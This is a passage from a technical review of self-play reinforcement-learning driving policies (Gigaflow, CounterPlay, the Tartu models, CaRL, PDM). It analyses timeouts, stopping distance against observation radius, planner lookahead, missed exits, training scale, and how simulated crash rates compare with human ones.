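The deadline remains because the episode still ends. But the last nine seconds make up only 7% of a full episode, whereas an entire Waymo scene lasts nine seconds.

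The Alberti team's policy with full numerical information averaged 15.4 goals in five-minute tests at normal traffic density, and 4.3% of its vehicles caused a collision. Spread evenly over five minutes, that is about 0.13% per nine seconds, compared with 0.5% for the 2025 policy. The difference can't be attributed to open-ended episodes, because the Alberti team's policy was also tested on its training maps and had a more detailed reward, and only its at-fault collisions were counted. A fair test would train otherwise identical policies with and without new goals.

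Such a test would also need a common measure of success. According to Emerge Lab, a vehicle that avoids collisions in PufferDrive's open-ended mode counts as successful if it reaches one of two goals, but a vehicle with three or four goals has to reach them all. Comparing collisions per hour of driving would avoid this inconsistency.

### Retrying from an earlier moment

CounterPlay leaves the goal and the nine-second deadline unchanged. It trains the policy to use that time better by going back to a moment before a failure and trying a different driving style.

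During self-play, the simulator saves its full state every five steps. When a vehicle fails, the program finds the highest value the critic gave to any state saved 0.5 to 6 seconds earlier. It then restarts from the latest saved state whose value is at or above the midpoint between that highest value and the value at the failure. For example, if the critic's estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the retry starts from the last saved state with a value of at least 0.5.

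From there, the program replays the original style and tries five others, ranging from cautious to aggressive. The other vehicles react to each attempt. A retry counts only if the vehicle reaches its goal by the original deadline without colliding or leaving the road. The retry also must not cause another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner than it otherwise would have. The program then repeats the best retry with new random draws to rule out luck.

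About 41% of the restarts produced an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the second run. The policy then trains to reproduce the successful behaviour at its normal setting, alongside ordinary self-play.

This extra training took one billion steps, 1% of the original amount. Afterwards, the policy completed 45.9% of the interactive drives that had timed out before, and 67.3% of the random ones. With the same amount of ordinary self-play instead, it completed only 4.9% and 6.8%. However, the retrained policy failed in 4.9% of the interactive drives it had previously completed, compared with 3.7% after ordinary self-play.

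These repairs show that many timeouts were avoidable within nine seconds. The remaining ones may have been avoidable too, since the program tries only five styles. Restarting one second before the failure is often too late to save the drive. Always restarting at that point gave an interactive score of 62.8, compared with 65.2 for restarting three seconds before and 66.6 for letting the critic choose the restart time.

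To test whether the retrained policy is simply more aggressive, the researchers trained another copy to imitate the aggressive style everywhere, without searching for failures. This copy scored 65.4, achieving most of the improvement, but caused collisions in 4.5% of drives. The policy trained on successful retries caused them in 2.6%, down from 3.75% before retraining. Faster driving therefore seems to fix most of the timeouts, and selecting retries seems to help mainly by teaching the policy where it can drive faster safely.

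The rule protecting other vehicles applies only while the program is choosing retries. The researchers did not measure how the retrained policy affected nearby vehicles, so some of the time it saves may come from making other drivers brake.

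## Short lookahead and limited sight

A vehicle can also fail because it prepares too late for a blocked lane or a highway exit, for example. How early it can prepare depends on how far ahead its planner looks and on its observation radius, the distance within which it receives information about roads and traffic. The discount factor also limits foresight, but only by affecting what a policy learns in training.

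Suppose a lorry has broken down 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. With an observation radius of 50 m, the car has no information about the lorry yet. With a radius of 100 m and a lookahead of two seconds, the planner has the lorry's position, but it checks only the next 40 m and finds no collision.

Cornelisse and colleagues' 2025 policy has no lookahead in this sense, because it turns the current observation directly into acceleration and steering. It can anticipate a crash only if it has learned which observations tend to come before one.

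### Stopping within the observation radius

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The 2025 policy can brake at up to 4 m/s² and receives vehicles and road points within 50 m, so the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is

√(2 × 4 × 50) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h

Above that speed, the vehicle can't stop for a stationary object that has just come into range.

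| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed if the object first appears at 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 28 m | No impact |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 50 m | Stops just in time |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 78 m | 15 m/s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 113 m | 22 m/s |

If the simulator measures the 50 m radius between the centres of the vehicles, two 5 m cars have only 45 m between their bumpers, so a car can stop in time only from 19 m/s or less. With the full 50 m, braking at 8 m/s², which a real car can manage on a dry road, would raise that limit to 28 m/s.

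Other vehicles are usually moving. When a car at 30 m/s comes up behind one at a steady 20 m/s, it only has to lose the difference in speed, and a gap of 12.5 m is enough for that. The policy's range is therefore ample for ordinary highway following, but too short for stopping at the end of a stationary queue. Oncoming traffic is harder because two cars that meet head-on in a narrow street must both stop within the 50 m between them, so neither can be going faster than about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

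The radius also limits the policy's view of the road. Slowing from 30 to 15 m/s for a bend takes 84 m, but the bend comes into range only 50 m ahead.

Cornelisse and colleagues list fast highways among the scenes with high collision rates. Limited sight would produce this result, but so could high speed alone, because it leaves less time to correct any mistake. They didn't test a larger observation radius or report collision rates by speed. A vehicle could also avoid the problem of limited sight by staying below 20 m/s, unless its goal is more than about 180 m away and it has to go faster to meet the nine-second deadline.

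Recordings of the highway crashes would help settle the question. If limited sight were the only problem, the recordings would show the vehicle braking as hard as it could from the moment the obstacle came within 50 m, and still hitting it. Researchers could also retrain the policy with a radius of 100 m, but that covers four times the area, so the policy's limit of 200 road points would give it a sparser picture of the road nearby.

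In cities, the simulation gives the policy more information than a real car would have, because it includes vehicles within 50 m even when a building hides them. Sisask and colleagues write that training for real roads will have to include hidden objects and detection errors. If a wall hides a stationary obstacle until the car is 15 m away, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 11 m/s (39 km/h) or less.

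### A wider view in CARLA

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) widened a policy's view and measured the effect. They trained the policy with PPO in CARLA and rewarded it mainly for the share of its route it completed. Its main input is an overhead image of its surroundings. In Roach, an earlier policy, this image extended only 30 m ahead, although traffic in the newer CARLA tests can reach 80 km/h. A car braking at 4 m/s² can stop within 30 m only if it is travelling at 56 km/h or less.

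The new image extends 78 m ahead instead of 30, 50 m behind instead of 8, and 64 m to each side instead of 19. To limit its size, the researchers reduced the resolution from five pixels per metre to two. They also stopped drawing the planned route between intersections. The driving score in the table is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

| Input | Driving score | Route completed | Rate of vehicle collisions | Rate of route deviations |
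| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m ahead, whole route drawn | 41 | 94% | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| 78 m ahead, route drawn only at intersections | 31 | 63% | 0.91 | 0.30 |

Collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but the driving score fell too because the policy took wrong turns more often. The view and the route changed together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the fall in collisions to both changes, because the policy received information about other vehicles earlier and could choose where to change lanes.

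The wider view also made learning harder because the image had more pixels and objects were smaller. With 30 times as much training data and larger batches, the driving score rose to 64 and the collision rate fell to 0.36. The researchers describe the wider view as important for scoring above 50, but they give no result for the narrow view with the same amount of training.

### Safe plans that lead to unavoidable crashes

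A planner can have all the information it needs and still act too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, its planner looks two seconds ahead, and a stationary lorry blocks the road 45 m away. At constant speed the car would travel 40 m in those two seconds, so the plan contains no collision and the planner may accept it. But the car needs 50 m to stop, so if it can't steer round the lorry, a crash is already unavoidable. By the time the lorry is 40 m away and the planner detects the collision, full braking can only reduce the impact speed to 9 m/s.

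Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, one from which every possible sequence of actions ends in a crash. Whether a state qualifies depends on what other road users do, since there is no crash if the lorry drives off in time.

One solution is a longer lookahead. At constant speed, a lookahead of T seconds covers vT metres, which has to be at least the stopping distance:

vT ≥ v²/(2a), so T ≥ v/(2a)

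At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² must start braking at least 2.5 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. At 30 m/s, it needs 3.75 seconds. A four-second lookahead is therefore enough for stationary obstacles at speeds up to 32 m/s (115 km/h), if the planner can detect them from 128 m away.

Another solution is a terminal constraint, which rejects any plan that ends in an unsafe state. Engineers can add one to model predictive control, a common planning method that repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first fraction of a second and plans again. For example, the constraint might require enough clear road at the end of the plan for the car to stop. In the lorry example, keeping the same speed for two seconds would then require 40 m of clear road for the plan and 50 m for braking, or 90 m in total.

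This guarantees that the planner always has a safe option. If the current plan and the braking after it are safe, then after 0.1 seconds the rest of that plan is still available and safe. Even a planner that looks only 0.1 seconds ahead would start braking at about 52 m, just in time, though a longer lookahead would let it slow down more gently. But the guarantee depends on correct predictions, and stopping isn't always safe, for example in the fast lane of a highway.

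The hybrid of PDM and PPO that Distelzweig and colleagues tested checks the PPO policy's actions only one second ahead. By the formula above, with braking of 4 m/s², one second is enough only up to 8 m/s (29 km/h). At higher speeds, an action can pass the check and still make a crash with a stationary object unavoidable. The PPO policy may have learned to brake earlier, but the check doesn't ensure that it does.

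A lookahead of four seconds doesn't guarantee timely braking either. The policy in *Lao Siji* plans four seconds ahead, and a separate rule limits the car's speed based on the estimated distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed that limit but kept the plan length the same, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in 433 AlpaSim scenes. This doesn't mean that four seconds is too short, because the policy's closed-loop training never included slowing down.

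### How PDM gets stuck

The rule-based planner PDM predicts four seconds ahead by assuming every other vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. Its 15 proposals all follow the current lane and differ only in target speed.

The constant-velocity prediction can be badly wrong. If a car travelling at 10 m/s starts braking at 4 m/s², it stops after 12.5 m, but PDM predicts that it will travel 40 m in the next four seconds. If a car is going round a roundabout of 15 m radius at 6 m/s, PDM predicts that it will continue in a straight line, which is 18 m off after four seconds. Frequent replanning limits the effect of these errors, because each new prediction starts from the car's latest speed and direction.

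Looking further ahead would make errors in predicting other vehicles' positions larger. If another vehicle accelerates steadily at 2 m/s², a constant-velocity prediction is 16 m off after four seconds and 64 m off after eight. A planner with an eight-second lookahead could therefore brake for collisions that would not happen.

PDM can also get stuck because it can't change lanes. Suppose a van has broken down 40 m ahead in its lane, the next lane is empty, and the goal is 100 m away. All 15 proposals stop behind the van, and once the car has stopped, they all keep it there. Increasing the lookahead to eight seconds, or even a minute, doesn't help, because none of the proposals goes round the van. The car needs proposals in the neighbouring lane, such as those that SPDM adds.

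PDM can also get stuck behind a driver who is giving way. It predicts that a stationary car will stay where it is, so if that car is waiting for PDM to go first, both may keep waiting. Distelzweig and colleagues report that cautious vehicles that give way often block PDM.

The hybrid planner can switch to the PPO policy in such cases, but on InterPlan it scored only 44.1 for progress along the route, about the same as PDM alone (44.9) and far below the PPO policy alone (69.6). The one-second check may be part of the reason, because pulling out of the lane lowers the scores for lane alignment and centring right away, while the benefit of passing the obstacle comes several seconds later. Running the hybrid with a longer check would test this.

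Passing an obstacle on a two-lane road requires looking far ahead. If the manoeuvre covers 60 m at 8 m/s, it takes 7.5 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 14 m/s travels 105 m. The passing car needs 165 m of clear road before it pulls out. A planner that predicts only four seconds ahead covers about half of the manoeuvre and could choose a plan that ends in the oncoming lane. The Tartu policy, which sometimes gets into standoffs with oncoming cars while overtaking, receives information only about vehicles within 100 m. It may have pulled out before the oncoming cars came into range, but Sisask and colleagues don't report how far away they were.

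None of these experiments varies only the lookahead and counts collisions. PDM would suit such a test because researchers could run it on the same scenes with lookaheads of two, four and eight seconds. If stopping distance is the main problem, high-speed crashes should become less common between two and four seconds and change little after that, while PDM should still get stuck behind parked vehicles just as often.

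### Missed exits and late lane changes

Drivers have to make some decisions well in advance. For example, a driver who wants to leave a highway may have to change lanes several hundred metres before the exit.

CaRL, the policy trained by Jaeger and colleagues, has two common failures in CARLA. Vehicles that have run a red light hit it from behind, and it misses highway exits. In the paper's example of a missed exit, the car continues along the highway instead of taking an exit on the left. Limited sight could contribute to the missed exits. If the simulator treats an exit as an intersection, the route there first appears in the image when the exit is 78 m away. At 80 km/h, that leaves 3.5 seconds to change lanes and turn off.

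The researchers instead link the wrong turns to drawing the route only at intersections. When they drew the whole route, their policies followed it so closely that they changed lanes exactly where it did, even if another car was in the way. Removing most of the route stopped this, but the policies then made turns less reliably.

A version of CaRL for nuPlan offers a rough comparison. Its image covers the same area but marks the road sections along the route without specifying a lane. Jaeger and colleagues describe this version colliding and being blocked by other traffic, but not missing turns. That fits their explanation, although nuPlan scenes last only 15 seconds and contain fewer opportunities to take a wrong turn.

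The discount factor may also discourage early lane changes. For a policy that makes ten decisions per second with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 seconds away counts for only 13% of its value. Moving into the exit lane early would therefore bring little benefit in training, and the delay from a slow lorry in that lane could easily outweigh it. CaRL uses the same discount factor, but nobody has tested whether a higher one would reduce its missed exits.

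Sisask and colleagues tested lane choice on their map of Tartu in 128 scenarios where a vehicle had to turn but started in the wrong lane. The policy began only one turn from the wrong lane, but before left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds in advance, or 14 to 42 m at 50 km/h. Before right turns, it changed lanes almost immediately in about 90% of cases, and more gradually.

The policy receives only its next two waypoints, which are about five seconds of driving apart, so it can't prepare for a turn that lies beyond them. But this limit applies equally to left and right turns, so it can't explain why the policy waits before one and not the other, and the researchers don't offer an explanation. The late lane changes worked in these scenarios, but the paper doesn't mention any other traffic in them. If there were a queue in the left-turn lane, a car that waited until two seconds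 before the turn might find no gap.

In the same paper's CARLA tests, the Tartu-trained policies left their route in 45% of scenarios by going the wrong way at an intersection. This often seemed to happen when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In one case, the car began to turn right, met stopped traffic and went back to the main road. It had evidently received the information about its turn in time, so seeing further ahead would probably not have helped.

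A policy also has to retain earlier information about the road ahead. In AlpaSim, each route message covers a stretch from about 42 to 80 m in front of the car. *Lao Siji* stores earlier messages so that the policy also has the part of the route nearest the car. When Gao and colleagues cleared these stored messages during testing, the number of scenes in which the car strayed too far from its route rose from 5 to 16 out of 433.

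### Long routes

Long routes may test foresight, but they also give a car more chances to fail. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on the 100 routes of Odyssey, released in October 2026, and counted in *LaWanle* how many of the benchmark's turns each model failed to reach. The table combines these counts with the models' route scores.

| Model | Odyssey route score | Turns not reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
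| UniAD | 4.6 | 32% |
| openpilot, before further training | 11.2 | Not reported |
| AutoVLA | 13.6 | 40% |
| DrivoR | 24.4 | 16% |
| WA-JEPA | 36.2 | 22% |
| Lao Siji | 49.4 | 1% |
| py123d_garage | 55.2 | 16% |

Plan length probably explains little of this range. AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA, Lao Siji and py123d_garage all have scores on NAVSIM, which tests four-second plans, yet their Odyssey scores range from 13.6 to 55.2. Route information may matter more. The highest-scoring model, py123d_garage, receives target points from the recorded drive, which reduces the need to work out where to go. Openpilot's score rose from 11.2 to 49.4 after it gained a route input and further training, some of it in closed loop.

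A planner that looks far enough ahead can still score low on a long route because short-range mistakes accumulate. py123d_garage passes 41% of Odyssey's turns and about 90% of straight stretches of the same length. If failures were independent, it would get through one turn and four straight stretches only about 27% of the time (0.41 × 0.9⁴).

A policy can complete long routes without predicting ahead. Gigaflow's network chooses each action directly from its current observation, yet it completed 99% of the distance on CARLA's Longest6 routes in a comparison by Sisask and colleagues. Their own best policy completed 67%, but Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and theirs had not, so the gap doesn't measure foresight. A better test would use the same junction twice, starting the car once in the correct lane shortly before it and once in the wrong lane several hundred metres away. If the car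 succeeds from the nearby start but reaches the junction in the wrong lane from the distant one, it can make the turn but fails to prepare for it.

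## Whether more training removes the failures

A simpler explanation for the remaining failures may be that training stopped too early. Cornelisse and colleagues ended their 2025 run after 24 hours and 2 billion steps (about six years of driving at 0.1 seconds per step), when results were still slowly improving.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained Gigaflow for a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds, or about 9,500 years and 1.6 billion km of driving. The run took less than ten days on eight GPUs and cost less than $8,000, based on the developers' estimate of under $5 per million km. If the 2025 failures came only from too little training, a policy with about 1,500 times as much experience should avoid most of them.

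### Variety in Gigaflow's training

Gigaflow's training differed from the 2025 run in its maps and goals as well as its length. It used only eight maps, all synthetic towns from CARLA, with 136 km of road in total. The simulator stretches, skews and mirrors these maps into 128 versions. It places up to 150 road users in each world and sends them to goals anywhere on the map, in episodes of up to six minutes. Many goals lie behind the vehicle, so the policy learned to make three-point turns or drive round the block. The 2025 policy rarely had such goals in training and often failed to reach them.

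Gigaflow gives each vehicle random reward weights. Reaching a goal or waypoint earns 1, and a collision subtracts between 0 and 3, depending on the vehicle, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s therefore ranges from 1 for the most reckless vehicles to 4 for the most careful, whereas the 2025 penalty was 0.75 at any speed.

Agent sizes also vary, from 0.8 to 7 m long and 0.8 to 3 m wide, which covers the range from a pedestrian to a small lorry. The policy receives the size of the agent it controls and adapts to it. In one test, a compact vehicle made a U-turn where a larger one made a three-point turn.

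Some road users are deliberately erratic. Up to 5% of road users occasionally receive no information about other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. Other vehicles can't tell which ones are erratic, so they can't safely rely on everyone to cooperate.

Most of this driving is uneventful, so the training program discards about 80% of it and keeps the moments that turned out clearly better or worse than the critic predicted. In shorter runs with about a third of the computing, a policy trained without this filter levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark. It also ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals. Which experience a policy trains on therefore matters even when there is plenty of it. CounterPlay's results support this, since its targeted retries fixed about ten times as many timeouts as the same amount of ordinary self-play.

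Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway, and the vehicles had to merge. After 1 billion training steps, only vehicles that started on the right got through. After 10 billion, vehicles from the left lane sometimes got through, and after 100 billion, every vehicle reliably did. In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, and the vehicles needed a trillion steps to succeed reliably.

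By this timetable, the 2025 policy's training ended long before it could have mastered either situation, but the timetable may not apply to a different network and different scenes. In both tests, copies of one policy drove all the vehicles, so the results show how well the copies learned to merge with one another.

### Gigaflow in other simulators

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single policy in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without any further training. Rule-based programs controlled the other vehicles.

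| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes, driving score | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan val14, score | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with no collision or off-road event | 99.16% | about 94.3% |

The earlier CARLA results come from the developers' own runs of a rule-based driver with full information about the traffic, and the earlier Waymax result comes from imitation learning.

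Performance on all three benchmarks levelled off during the training run. The developers argue that Gigaflow was approaching the best possible score on them. In CARLA, they attribute 33% of the infractions to gridlock caused by CARLA's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road without reacting to anyone, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights, which leaves about three in ten infractions outside these categories. In nuPlan and Waymax, they traced nearly all the collisions to other road users or faulty starting positions.

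If they are right, more training will fix few further failures on these benchmarks. Performance can also plateau when a policy has learned all it can from driving with copies of itself. This seems to have happened to the policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained for 100 billion steps, which kept colliding with IDM cars.

### The Tartu models

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach with fewer resources. Their map of Tartu has 436 km of lanes and ranges from residential streets to junctions with 16 incoming lanes. The vehicles drive among parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. Each vehicle gets up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart, and receives a reward of 0.25 for each one it reaches. Episodes last 20 to 40 seconds.

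They trained two networks. The Transformer can relate every object it observes to every other object. The Deep Sets network condenses each type of object into a single summary, but it has a memory. Each network has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. The Deep Sets network runs faster, so it trained on 11 times as much experience in the same time.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
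| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training experience | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| CARLA collisions with vehicles per km | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CARLA red-light violations per km | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
| Waymax scenes with an off-road event but no collision | 2.07% | 1.45% | 0.41% |

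The CARLA rows are for the Leaderboard 1.0 test routes. A CARLA score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, and the penalty for running a red light is nearly as severe as the one for hitting another vehicle. The Transformer would have scored 84 with no infractions, so infractions account for 55 of the 64 points that separate it from Gigaflow.

More training under the same reward probably wouldn't remove most of the red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues estimate that in 84% of the violations they inspected, the light turned red after the vehicle had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the vehicle has not fully entered the intersection, but the Tartu reward does not penalize it, so the obvious remedy would be to change the reward.

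The Transformer's collision rates in CARLA are broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Across three benchmarks, it had 15 collisions with other vehicles. Five were sideswipes, three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two followed a failure to yield at a four-way stop. In three others, another vehicle hit it from behind. One was a head-on collision caused by a car in the wrong lane, and in the last, the vehicles were already in contact when the route began.

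Waymax gives better evidence of a difference in driving skill, because its score ignores traffic rules and neither Gigaflow nor the Tartu models had trained on its roads. The Transformer collided five times as often as Gigaflow there. Sisask and colleagues sorted 56 Waymax failures by what went wrong:

| Failure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Another vehicle appears in front of or inside the tested car at the start | 20% |
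| The car drives too close to the road edge and hits it | 18% |
| The car turns away from the edge too sharply and its rear hits it | 14% |
| A vehicle ahead or to the side brakes, and the car hits it | 14% |
| The car leaves too little room when passing another vehicle | 13% |
| The car enters another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hits it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

Many of the failures in the top row may be unavoidable. Even with all of them removed, the Transformer would still fail in about 2.9% of scenes, compared with 0.84% for Gigaflow with none of its failures removed. Nearly two-fifths of the failures involve other vehicles, moving or stationary, slightly more than involve the road edge. The list doesn't include the type of road, so we can't tell from it whether roundabouts or tight corners are over-represented.

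### Differences besides scale

The gap between Gigaflow and the Tartu models doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because too much else differed. Gigaflow had 15 to 167 times as much experience and ten times as many parameters, but it had also trained on CARLA's maps, which may have helped it with the tight turns where the Tartu policy sometimes got stuck.

Gigaflow also receives better directions than the Tartu models. Its observation includes the distance to the next goal from points on the surrounding lanes, which helps it choose a route at a complicated junction. The Tartu models, which often took wrong turns in CARLA, receive only their next two waypoints.

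The traffic also differed. Some of Gigaflow's vehicles brake without warning, but Sisask and colleagues don't describe any that do. In 14% of the inspected Waymax failures, the car hit a vehicle that had braked. Adding erratic drivers to the Tartu training might reduce these failures without increasing its scale.

The two Tartu networks are more directly comparable because they share a map and a reward. The Deep Sets network had 11 times as much experience but collided about twice as often in Waymax, so the type of network apparently mattered more than the amount of experience. In preliminary tests, model size made little difference, although larger models may need longer training to show a benefit.

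Sisask and colleagues propose larger models, longer training, and rewards or human data that teach traffic rules directly. To find out how much each contributes, they could train the same Transformer for ten times as long and compare it with a separate run of the original length that changes only the reward or the traffic.

### Self-play from camera views

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) studied scale in a more controlled way, using camera-based policies, in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They built a simulator, Gigapixel, that draws each vehicle's camera view using simple boxes and lines. They first trained a small teacher policy on numerical observations for 25 billion steps of self-play. They then applied DAgger to self-play to train a larger camera-based student, which drove every vehicle in the scene. From each situation the student reached, the teacher drove on for four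 seconds in a copy of the simulation, and the student learned to plan the same path.

The researchers trained the same student in three ways and tested each version on 1,000 unseen scenes during training. Plain imitation levelled off at around 100 million steps. Self-play kept improving throughout its 150 million steps and stayed ahead of a version that controlled only one car per scene. After the researchers adapted the vision network to real images, the ranking was the same in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM, where imitation scored 18.6, the single-car version 30.1 and self-play 33.2.

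More experience helped only when the student trained in situations that its own driving had produced. Because the student learns by copying the teacher, the teacher's mistakes probably limit how much the student can improve.

In one example, a car starts close to the road edge. The self-play student slows down and steers back into its lane, while a policy trained on human driving doesn't steer enough and leaves the road. A larger test on NAVSIM-v2, the successor to NAVSIM, supports this example. It scores plans from recorded positions and then from positions shifted away from the human driver's path. The table shows scores out of 100 for keeping the plan within the drivable area.

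| Planner and training | Recorded positions | Shifted positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single plan, human driving | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| Single plan, self-play | 78.9 | 77.4 |
| Choice of 64 plans, human driving | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| Choice of 64 plans, self-play | 95.8 | 92.9 |

Self-play helps much more from the shifted positions, where the car has to recover. Other training can also teach recovery. The 64-plan planner reached 91.6 from these positions when trained on both human driving and simulated recovery data.

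Self-play also changed how the policy failed. On HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the self-play version of the 64-plan planner scored 21.6 and the version trained on human driving scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the self-play version often gave way and got stuck, while the human-trained version tended to drive fast enough to escape. Across all HUGSIM scenes, the self-play version's collisions were slower, averaging 1.95 m/s compared with 5.27 m/s for the human-trained version.

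Yin and colleagues trained Alberti from simple camera views, without a teacher. After 50 billion steps and about 35 million km, all five measures, including collisions and off-road events, had improved overall, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Some of Alberti's failures may depend more on its camera images than on the amount of training. In its own traffic, it ran red lights about six times as often as a policy that received numerical observations and trained for the same number of steps. The researchers suggest that traffic lights are too small in its 96-by-54-pixel images. Separate policies trained with sharper images reached more goals and drove further between infractions, but their collision rates hardly changed.

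### Crashes per hour and per kilometre

The 2025 policy's rate of one crash every half hour is hard to compare with human rates, which are usually given per kilometre. Half an hour of driving covers 30 km at 60 km/h but only 10 km at 20 km/h, and Cornelisse and colleagues don't report an average speed.

The human crash rate depends on what counts as a crash and where people drive. A study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco found one crash per 24,800 km, while the 2025 paper cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States as a whole. The policy crashes between about 800 and 80,000 times as often as people do, depending on the speed and the human rate chosen.

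Simulated collisions also include contacts that never happened on the road. In Waymax, recorded human driving has a collision rate of 0.61% per eight-second scene, or one collision every 22 minutes, so most of these collisions must come from errors in the recordings. The 2025 test probably had fewer such errors, but nobody has measured how many remained.

Gigaflow's collision rate depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Its 187 Waymax collisions occurred in about 98 hours of driving, or about one every half hour. The rate falls to about one every 20 hours if only the five collisions that the developers judged avoidable are counted.

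### Three million kilometres among copies

In self-play, Gigaflow drives 3 million km between collisions or off-road events. That is nearly four times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, but it doesn't show that Gigaflow drives more safely than people.

The test ran on the training maps, with 50 copies of the policy in each world. The developers gave every vehicle the strongest collision penalty and removed the random variation in how vehicles handled. They also let the policy make 15 decisions per second, instead of about three in training, and made it treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were, so that they kept extra distance. All the road users were at least 1.5 m wide, so the test included no pedestrians. The policy averaged 17.5 years of driving per incident, at an average speed of only about 20 km/h.

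Settings like these can greatly change the result. In Yin and colleagues' simulator, whose design follows Gigaflow's, a policy with full numerical information drove only 34 km between infractions at normal traffic density. That policy had one-twentieth of the training. Its infractions also include red-light violations, but these were a small share of the total. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the roughly 90,000-fold gap between its result and Gigaflow's.

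In self-play, copies of a policy can also make up for each other's mistakes. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the other driver avoids the crash 999 times out of 1,000. Crashes then happen once in a million encounters. If the same policy meets drivers who don't compensate, it crashes once in 1,000 encounters. A long distance between incidents in self-play therefore doesn't show whether the policy rarely makes mistakes or its copies are good at correcting them.

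Gigaflow did far worse in other traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the Waymax drives as shorter than 100 m, so the 44,097 scenes total at most about 4,400 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 880 km, although with so few collisions the true rate could be a few times higher or lower. In CARLA, which stages dangerous situations, Gigaflow collided with another vehicle about once every 12 to 14 km on two of the three benchmarks.

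A fairer comparison with people would put one copy of the policy among realistic human drivers and count only crashes serious enough for a police report. The policy would have to drive about 2.5 million km without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once every 829,000 km, the figure Gigaflow's developers cite for US drivers. Gigaflow simulates that distance in about 20 minutes, but it fills the roads with copies of the policy. Building a traffic model that reproduces how people react, including when they make mistakes, would be much harder than simulating the distance.
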